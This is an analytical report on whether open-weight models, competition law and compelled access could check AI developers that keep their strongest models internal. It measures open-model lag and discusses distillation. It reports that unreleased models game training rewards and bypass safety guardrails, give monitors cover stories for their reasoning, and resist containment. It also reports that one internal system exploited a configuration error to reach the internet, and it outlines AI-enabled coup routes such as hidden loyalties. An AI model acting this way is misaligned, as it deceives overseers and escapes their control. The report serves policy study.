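# Whether open-weight models, antitrust law and compelled access can check an AI developer that withholds its best models

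## Withheld models and the proposed remedies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets by training the program on data. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time, whether or not the public can use them. Most people know them as closed models, whose weights the developer keeps and which outsiders can use, if at all, through the developer's service. Other developers publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and use to run the model. A withheld model is a working model that its developer does not offer for general sale or use. The developer can still put it to internal use, meaning its own work, such as research, coding or products.

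Some writers who expect AI to spread slowly through society think the main danger is a political one, that a few companies or officials will gain too much power because they control the best systems. They want to spread the capability around. Several kinds of policy serve that aim, and each comes with some vocabulary:

- Open-weight releases help followers, the developers whose best models are behind the frontier. The number to watch is the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a follower's. One yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model by combining many benchmarks. Followers can also catch up by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.
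- Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, limits what a dominant firm may do to its rivals. A refusal to deal is a firm's decision not to supply a rival or customer, and it is only sometimes illegal. A rival's case may turn on whether the firm controls an essential facility: an input that a monopolist controls, that rivals need, and that they cannot reasonably duplicate.
- Compelled access is a legal order that makes a developer let others use or copy something it would rather keep. A court might issue one in an antitrust case, or a government might try to under emergency powers.
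- Public compute is computing capacity for AI that a government funds and allocates, for instance to universities.
- Transparency duties oblige a developer to tell a regulator or the public what it has built and how it has tested it.

Most of these measures were developed for models that companies sell. Staff at two of the leading developers are now debating whether to keep releasing their best models, so it matters which measures would still have any effect if those developers stopped.

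### Four kinds of withholding

The mildest kind of withholding is delayed release, where the developer plans to publish the model later. OpenAI wrote on 18 November 2026 that it now holds models back when it needs more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026). Some delay is ordinary. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, according to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025).

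Under restricted release, a developer gives access only to customers, partners or agencies it chooses. A developer can also sell a model while withholding some of its capabilities. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but would at first reserve the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Anthropic had gone further in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but said the model was too dangerous for public release (Kutuzov, *Particularly dangerous*, 2026).

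When a model is for internal use only, nobody outside the company can use it. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased "research" version of Claude. Access can also be limited to part of the company. Stix and colleagues distinguish between models open to all staff, models open to selected teams, and models only the leadership can use. If only the leadership can use a model, most employees would have nothing to leak.

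In the last kind of withholding, a developer reserves a model for a government, so its agencies can use the model but the public cannot. In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models it built only for United States national-security agencies. This is a mild case because Anthropic sells closely related models commercially.

These kinds overlap. Developers usually use a delayed model internally before release, and outsiders cannot tell it from one that will never be released.

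### The Axios report of November 2026

Mills's article, published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, is the best public evidence that AI companies are discussing a general policy of keeping models for internal use only. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told her that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than anything they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Recent advances in mathematics, science, cybersecurity and AI research had shocked researchers, though the internal models do not yet surpass human intellect in virtually every field.

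Her sources described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns a reward for passing tests. More capable models get better at gaming the reward, and some bypass safety guardrails if that raises the score. The second is that the most advanced internal models are harder to monitor. Researchers have long checked models by having them write out their reasoning step by step, but these models write out less of it, and some have produced cover stories for the people reading it. In internal tests, the sources found the models difficult, and at times impossible, to contain or control.

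People inside the companies disagree about what to do. Some think the problems are fixable, while others want to stop training new models altogether. A middle option is to keep future frontier models for internal deployment. In one version, the companies would offer outsiders products for business, science or mathematics but keep the full model in-house. Customers would get some of the benefit, but the developer would compete with any customer that wanted to build such products itself. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports some researchers' objection that keeping models internal does not remove the danger, because internal testing and use also carry risks.

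In reply, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. The spokesperson added that delays to the pre-training of a recent model had given the company time to improve security. Infobae also reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. Neither company ruled out keeping models internal, though Anthropic came closer to arguing against treating that as a safety measure.

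The article does not report a general decision to withhold models, and Infobae notes that neither company has announced that it will stop releasing them. The description "far more powerful" is the judgement of insiders, with no benchmark score or outside test to support it. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* observes that the article names none of the employees and gives no answer from executives to the charge that they will put profit before safety. People who talk to reporters may also be more worried than their colleagues. Some employees have expressed concern publicly, though. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the United States government to support international work on tools for regulating the pace of development. The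 letter does not address who should get to use the models.

### The case for diffusion

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for spreading capability in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society greatly but took decades to do so. They separate invention (new methods, such as a better language model) from innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the social process by which adoption rises). Invention can be fast while the other three stay slow. Factories gained little from electric dynamos for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners first had to redesign the whole factory around production lines.

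Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argue that both benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, and that the speed of progress in methods matters little on its own. The risks they rank highest come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests: inequality, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and concentrated power. They write that guarding against these risks means preventing concentration, "which often means making powerful AI more widely available".

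They compare two strategies. Nonproliferation limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, through export controls, licences to build or distribute models, or bans on open weights. Resilience prepares society to absorb harm, mostly by strengthening defences at the points an attack would reach. Against phishing, for example, they would rather improve email filters and browsers than try to build a model that cannot write a persuasive email.

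They object to nonproliferation partly on practical grounds. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, states can easily afford to train them, and cheaper hardware and better algorithms keep making them easier to build. Enforcement would have to become harsher every year just to remain as effective.

Restriction also creates dangers. It would "decrease competition and increase concentration in the market for AI models". When many applications run on the same model, one vulnerability exposes all of them, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce neglects its other defences, so it is in trouble if someone leaks the weights or an adversary learns to train its own model. And if only a few companies have the expertise to build the best models, only their researchers get the deep access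 that safety research needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor sort their proposed policies into four groups. They think three of these help whatever AI turns out to be: protecting democratic foundations such as a free press; building technical and institutional capacity, including through transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems; and direct measures such as early-warning systems and whistleblower protections. The fourth group includes "promoting competition, including through open model releases, ensuring AI is widely available for defense", and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that this group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and staying ready to change course. In his *AI as Normal Technology* slides, Narayanan shortens the whole programme to "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Other advocates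 of diffusion add antitrust enforcement and public compute, for much the same reasons.

### Capability that never diffuses

Open release and competition act on what a developer publishes or sells, but a capability can give its holder power without being published or sold. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the most alarming version of this concern in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, especially soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems able to do that work would remove this check. The paper describes three routes to a coup: AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties built into a system, and exclusive access by a few people to capabilities such as cyber offence, weapons development or strategic planning. A withheld model provides exclusive access, and the people who have it could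 use the model in a coup without selling it to anyone.

Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety research organisation Apollo Research, reach a similar conclusion from the economics of AI research. Suppose a company's best model can do much of the work of its own AI researchers. Selling access then brings in revenue but also helps rivals, while internal use speeds up the next model, which speeds up the one after. The company could come to sell less and less of its best work. Since the gains would come largely from better software, there might be no new data centre for outsiders to notice.

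Stix and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. They assume that algorithmic efficiency normally improves threefold a year and that internal AI raises this to ninefold. The company then gets a normal year's improvement after *t* years, where 9^*t* = 3. This gives *t* = 0.5, or six months. They describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but it only doubles the rate, because nine is three squared. Tripling it would mean a 27-fold improvement a year, and a normal year's improvement would take four months. Either way, the acceleration is assumed, and nobody has measured it.

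Stix and colleagues' scenarios about power are just as hypothetical. In one, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model and begin to use it for their own ends, perhaps after a harmless start. Ordinary corporate abuse needs human subordinates, who leave paper trails and sometimes object, but in this scenario software does their work. In another, a government comes to depend on the company's AI for critical work, and political power gradually shifts to whoever controls the AI, without anyone planning it. Stix and colleagues concede that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally, which limits their evidence and is also much of what they object to. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a related problem in the law, where obligations apply mainly when a company releases a system externally and little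 disclosure is required about internal development and use.

Narayanan and Kapoor have not answered this objection directly. One reason they give for decentralisation is their worry about a company so powerful that its mistakes could take down civilisation with it. They also criticise developers who would build "AI organizations" under their own control, in parallel with existing institutions, which is quite close to internal use at scale. But criticising the practice does not prevent it, and decentralisation requires models that others can obtain. The essay does not cover military AI, so it offers little on models that a government reserves for its armed forces.

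Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, comes closest to a reply. They write that what the public can use trails the frontier by "at most a few months". If so, a developer gains little by withholding a model. But they attribute the short gap both to open-weight models and to the access that frontier developers sell through their services, and a developer that withholds its best model does not sell access to it. Moreover, the essay is about governments restricting what companies release, and does not discuss companies that prefer not to release.

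In the same essay, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and growth. They concede that misuse is different, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. That seems equally true of a developer using its own model, so the concession helps the other side.

They have a better reply, which is that a capable model does not immediately give its developer power. A company with a brilliant unreleased model still has to run clinical trials, build factories and persuade regulators, and it faces the same delays as anyone else. This reply looks right for medicine or manufacturing, but much weaker for work done inside a computer, where the developer can be the first to use its own model and needs nobody's permission. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI when Stix and colleagues wrote. The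 objection about withheld models therefore has most force for AI research and cyber operations, and less for the wider economy, where a company must eventually sell something to profit from its model.

### Three questions for every remedy

A remedy for withheld models can fail in several ways, and these questions separate them:

- Would outsiders know that the capability exists? A rival cannot sue over a model it has never heard of, and a regulator cannot ask to inspect one. Anyone with an account can test a released model. For the models in the Axios report, the public has anonymous testimony and some published mathematics, which is enough to know that something is there but not what else it can do.
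- What would the remedy give outsiders, or forbid the developer? Weights, paid access, a confidential briefing and a grant of computing time are very different things to receive. Public compute could help a university train its own model without giving it anything of the leader's. A transparency duty could tell a regulator everything about a model while leaving the developer free to use it as before.
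- Would it act before the developer has used its lead? Litigation can take years, and Kapoor and Narayanan measure the public's lag in months. If internal use does speed up research, the lead may also grow while the case is pending, and an order to share the old model would then hand rivals something its owner has already replaced.

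## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Several groups have measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Most estimates fall between three and ten months, roughly in line with Kapoor and Narayanan's "few months". But these figures cover almost none of the models that developers withhold, because nobody can score a model without access to it.

### Epoch AI's four months

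The best-known estimate comes from Epoch AI, which reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by four months on average since January. It used its Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The calculation goes like this:

1. Pick a day between 1 January and 28 May 2026, and find the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already out.
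2. Look back through the leading models of the past, and find the most recent date on which the leader of the time was not significantly better than that open model.
3. Count the days since that date. This is the lag for the day.
4. Repeat for every day in the period and take the average.

Epoch counts an open model as having caught up when the old leader is "not significantly better". It tests this with a bootstrap, because an ECI score is estimated from whatever benchmark results exist and so comes with error. Epoch draws a random sample from its benchmark results, in which some results appear several times and others drop out, and recalculates every model's score. It repeats this many times, and the open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher than the old leader in at least 5% of the redraws.

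This standard is generous, since a model that loses 94 redraws out of 100 still counts as level. If the open model's best single estimate has to be higher than the old leader's, the average lag rises to six months. The 5% rule also tends to give a shorter lag when data is poorer, because a model with fewer benchmark results has a wider spread and so more easily counts as having caught up.

Kimi K2.6 illustrates the stricter version. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released this open-weight model on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The frontier had passed that level on 18 November 2025, when Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind at release. Its lag then grew by a day every day and passed six months by late May.

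Epoch also measures the gap in points, which doesn't require a bootstrap test to determine whether one model has caught up with another. On an average day, the best closed model was 8 points ahead (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The two results can be compared by converting points to months. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 8-point gap equals 6.9 months (8 ÷ 14 × 12), and the interval of 7 to 11 points equals 6 to 9.4 months. At 15 points a year, the gap would be 6.4 months. These figures fit the six-month estimate much better than the four-month headline, which depends on the lenient test.

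In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged three months and about 7 points since January 2023, so it has, if anything, widened a little. But a one-month difference is weak evidence, because score revisions can be larger than that. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch's May 2026 table and 161.7 in a later one, a change equal to two months of progress at the frontier.

### One model, seven answers

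Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The model is a good test case because so many people measured it.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested GLM-5.2's hacking skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the results. On a set of 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. The easiest of these tasks need only a technical background, and the hardest need more than ten years' experience in security. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

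The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines tests in software, science, mathematics and hacking, and puts the model level with GPT-5.2, from December 2025. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.6. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the company Artificial Analysis, to find the earliest closed model that was at least as good.

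| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matches | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own view of its coding, quoted by CAISI | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Three weeks to two months |
| Artificial Analysis index, in yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
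| AISI, network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI without the bootstrap test | None exactly; Gemini 3 Pro was the first to score higher | 7 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the tests demand. Open-weight models seem to do better on short, well-defined tasks than on long ones. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on AISI's narrow tasks, but on the simulated network it could not match a model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when it was released. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

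Whether the questions are public probably matters even more, because developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to benchmarks that anyone can download. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI benchmark in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. On SWE-bench Verified, a well-known public set of software problems, they scored 75.3% and 81.0%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so tuning may not fully explain why the gap is smaller on the public benchmark, but a buyer who looked only at that benchmark would think the two models nearly equal.

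A tally over 17 benchmarks shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Open models reached each score threshold roughly eight to ten months after the first closed model on private benchmarks, and four to six months after on public ones. Part of the difference may be an artefact, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse. Still, Epoch cites open models' weaker performance on private benchmarks as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

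A test cannot show a lag when older and newer leading models all get nearly every question right. On one set of competition mathematics problems in CAISI's report, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%.

Finally, the measured lag depends on the day chosen. The benchmark tally and yaroslavvb's figure both measure it on the day an open model catches up, when it is smallest. Epoch also counts the days between catch-ups.

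AISI put the gap at four to seven months for 2026, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. Because AISI ran both sets of tests, this is better evidence that the gap is narrowing than a comparison between organisations would be. But these tests cover only hacking, and Epoch's broader measure shows the gap widening slightly.

### Kimi K3 and after

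The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its weights on the 27th. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but K3 was beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding tests. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

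Broader measures suggest a gap of months, not weeks. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI, a level the frontier had passed with GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, 4.4 months before K3's announcement. It was about 5 points below Claude Fable 5, the leader at the time, which at 14 points of progress a year is also 4.4 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi put the gap at four months or more and guessed six, because he expected the model to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. K3 was still a big step. An average hides such jumps in the gap, which had been more than 10 points a month earlier with GLM-5.2.

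Kimi K3 trailed the frontier by more on hacking. In a joint preliminary test, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so in 20 cases on average. The agencies did not convert these results into a lag in months. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* comes closest to dating the gap. It reports that Kimi K3 could solve some tasks in a suite on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025 and closed models had their first successes in early 2026.

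The pattern recurred with Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that it had beaten both leading American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. By October, Epoch had scored it on a cyber version of the ECI, where it was the best open-weight model but was at the level the closed frontier had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

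Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. So developers behind the frontier also hold models back, and the public can still be waiting for an open equivalent after one of them has built it.

### Lag behind releases and lag behind what exists

Epoch says its figure may also be too low because leading closed developers "do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial, or competitive reasons". A model needs enough public benchmark results to get an ECI score. Epoch's May 2026 table lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as "Unreleased" and gives no score for it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is missing from Epoch's later list of frontier models.

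CAISI was able to test Mythos Preview, which gives a rare view of a model under restricted release. On the browser-exploit benchmark, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. That was 19 points behind GPT-5.5, the best generally available model in the comparison, at 40.7%, and 36 points behind Mythos Preview, at 57.2%. But on CAISI's other benchmarks, Mythos Preview was mostly close to the best released models and sometimes below them. A restricted model can be far ahead in one dangerous skill without being far ahead in general, and a single index would not show this difference.

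For a model that its developer eventually releases, the relation is simple:

total lag = time held back + follower's lag behind the release

OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. In Epoch's later table, o3 scores 147.1, and the first open-weight model with a higher score is Kimi K2.5, from 27 January 2026.

- From announcement to release: 3.8 months.
- From release to the first open-weight model that scored higher: 9.4 months.
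- Total: 13.2 months.

This is a minimum, because OpenAI's staff must have had a working o3 before they announced it. The April version may also have differed from the December one. The 9.4 months is longer than most of the figures above because it measures how long the rest of the world waited for an open equivalent of a particular leading model, which is what matters to someone worried about exclusive access. Epoch instead takes an open model and measures how long ago the frontier passed its level. By that measure, Kimi K2.5 was less than six months behind when it came out, since it had surpassed o3 and was close to GPT-5. A more lenient test would shorten the 9.4 months but not the 3.8 months.

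Stix and colleagues report that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it on 14 March 2023. The first open-weight model with a higher ECI score was Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released on 23 July 2024, sixteen months after GPT-4's release and about twenty-two months after OpenAI's staff began to use it. GPT-4's score is uncertain enough that a somewhat earlier open model may already have matched it, and followers now catch up faster. But a six-month head start would also be a bigger lead today. At 14 ECI points a year, it comes to 7 points, nearly as much as the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026.

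The formula doesn't apply if the developer never releases the model, because the time held back has no end and there is no release from which to measure a follower's lag. The only gap left to measure is the time until somebody else builds a model as good, and no lag figure measures that directly.

A short lag is still some evidence that one company could not keep a capability to itself permanently. It shows that several companies can build models close to the recent frontier without the leader's weights, so a leader that merely withheld a model would probably not be alone at that level for many years.

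The measured lag is a weaker guide than it seems to how quickly open-weight models would catch up with a withheld model. Nearly all the measured catching up took place while the leader's models were on sale, when followers could study them and in some cases train on their outputs. Nobody knows how much slower it would have been if those models had been withheld. The figures also cover only past progress. AISI warns that its estimate of four to seven months does not predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. A withheld model might make an equally large jump.

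The published lag can shrink because developers withhold more. Suppose the leading companies had stopped releasing models in July 2026, with Claude Fable 5 as the last and best, and open-weight models had kept improving by 14 points a year from Kimi K3's level. The open-weight models would have caught up with Claude Fable 5 in 4.4 months, and the published lag would have fallen to zero. Suppose also that the companies had nothing better than Claude Fable 5 in July, but their internal models then improved by 28 points a year, twice as fast as before. After 4.4 months, those internal models would have been 10 points ahead of the open-weight ones, twice the gap at the start.

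## How followers catch up without access to the leading model

A developer that keeps its best model to itself stops followers from training on the model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Followers can still read published research, cut their training costs, find the same methods independently, or try harder because they know somebody has solved the problem. The resulting slowdown would depend largely on how much of their progress has come from distillation, and the evidence on that is poor.

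### How distillation works

In distillation, a "teacher" model produces examples and a "student" model learns to imitate them:

1. The follower writes many prompts in areas where it wants to improve, such as coding.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the responses, along with the teacher's written reasoning if it can get it.
3. It throws out bad responses, sometimes with a model as the judge.
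4. It trains the student to predict the remaining text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that "distillation" originally meant only training a student model on the probability that the teacher gave to every possible output. A customer usually sees only the finished text, which carries less information. But a follower can also train its model on the teacher's grades. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude grade answers to provide rewards for reinforcement learning.

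A small model can learn far more from a stronger model's worked solutions than from answers alone. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model that solved only 0.76% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. After training on questions and answers alone, it solved 3.43%. After training on worked solutions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's commercial models, it solved between 52% and 55%. Worked solutions added much less on MATH, a harder set, where questions and answers alone raised the score from 1% to 11% and worked solutions raised it to between 12% and 16%. The near-zero starting score also suggests that the small model may have been failing partly because of the format of its answers. The experiment therefore can't show how much worked solutions would improve a large model that is already good.

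Larger student models keep more of the teacher's ability. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%. Epoch AI calculates that the distillation took only about 4 billion tokens of examples.

*Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) puts the processor time needed to distill an 8-billion-parameter model at about 622 hours, against an estimated 1.2 million hours to train one from scratch. But distillation depends on a teacher model that somebody else has already trained, and a follower near the frontier still has to build a very large model of its own. Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed for broad ability by several times, which would narrow but not close the roughly tenfold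 gap in computing between many followers and the leaders. Distilled models may also do worse outside the skills that their developers targeted, and a follower that wants strong reasoning probably has to do large-scale reinforcement learning itself.

### How much followers have distilled

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of 28.8 million more in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are larger again:

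| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

Epoch AI uses a figure of roughly 10,000 tokens an exchange. At that rate, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges alone would come to about 130 billion tokens, more than thirty times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. But Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing their own customers' requests to Claude and returning its answers, so some of the exchanges mainly served those customers rather than providing training data.

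In September, three United States agencies made the strongest claim about how much distillation had helped Chinese companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls it "the critical core" of their development and says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. The advisory bases its claim about distillation's importance on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence of how good the models would have been without them. Some details are also doubtful. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

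Anthropic has an interest here too, because it supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that distillation explains much of the Chinese progress that critics cite as proof that the controls have failed. It says that its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) says that China has rejected the accusations. It also notes a report that the American company Thinking Machines used outputs from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early training of its Inkling model. Distillation clearly happens on a large scale and probably helps a good deal. Comparing a near-frontier model trained with a leader's outputs to the same model trained without them would settle how much it helps, but nobody has published that comparison.

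### Distillation when the best model is withheld

Nobody can distil a model without its outputs. All the campaigns Anthropic described targeted models on general sale, and it had seen no attempts against Claude Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which the general public cannot use. Partial restrictions also seem to hinder distillation. Z.ai tried to collect examples of hacking from Claude Fable, found that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. It still produced GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model at hacking.

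Followers can distil a withheld model's successors as soon as the developer sells them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Access to smaller models may also be enough, because developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones for customers, and a follower that trains on a cheaper model indirectly gains some of the large one's ability. It may gain quite a lot. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the smaller model did considerably worse on some benchmarks.

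Mills's sources described an option in which a company would sell products for science or mathematics and keep the full model in-house. Followers could then learn whatever skills the products displayed, but not the skills that the company used only internally, which would probably include research on AI itself.

### Research papers and the knowledge that something works

Followers have sometimes nearly matched a breakthrough with little information about how it was made. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, according to Epoch AI. The team knew the outline of the design but not the specific architecture or the training methods. DeepMind published those details on the same day that the team published its own model, RoseTTAFold. On the field's standard contest, RoseTTAFold scored about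 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%. By Epoch's rough estimate, RoseTTAFold used half as much computing power.

Knowing that a capability is possible can help followers reproduce it. Epoch compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one runner had done it, others knew it was possible and trained for it. OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, had a similar effect, and several developers produced reasoning models within months. But o1 is a less useful precedent for withheld models, because OpenAI sold access to it and followers could study how it behaved.

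SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* also describes followers starting to catch up once a model is released. In the cycle it describes, a leading company trains an impressive model and deploys it at scale, and other developers then work out what the company did. It claims that in each new era, open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up as in the previous one.

A withheld model can still prompt rivals to try to match it if they hear about it. When an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, every rival learned that a language model could do such work, though not how. If a company also kept the results secret, followers would lose this signal.

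Companies can also publish less of their research. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted much of an outside report on how AI was speeding up its work. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the details risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Researchers still spread information when they talk or change jobs, but Epoch AI doubts that this favours followers much, since leaders learn from followers too, especially from open ones. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release might need three months to train a model with it.

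### Cheaper training and independent rediscovery

Better algorithms let a follower reach a given level of ability with less computing power, even without access to the leader's model. How quickly the required computing power falls is disputed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's level 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match the leader's current model after about two and a half years.

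The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that the rate is closer to sixtyfold a year, which would shorten the wait to under seven months. A commenter objects that falling costs on benchmarks overstate real progress, but also thinks that threefold a year is too low. The estimates differ partly because the GPT-2 figure covers only a model's initial training on text, while benchmark-based figures also include savings from distillation. Followers that cannot distill from the best models could not count on the faster rate.

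Followers might also discover the leader's methods for themselves. Epoch AI is sceptical that they can do this faster than richer companies, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power and some ideas only help in very large models. OpenAI and Google produced many of the field's most notable advances, so another frontier company is the most likely to reproduce a withheld model's capabilities, and it might withhold its model too.

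### Will followers keep publishing weights?

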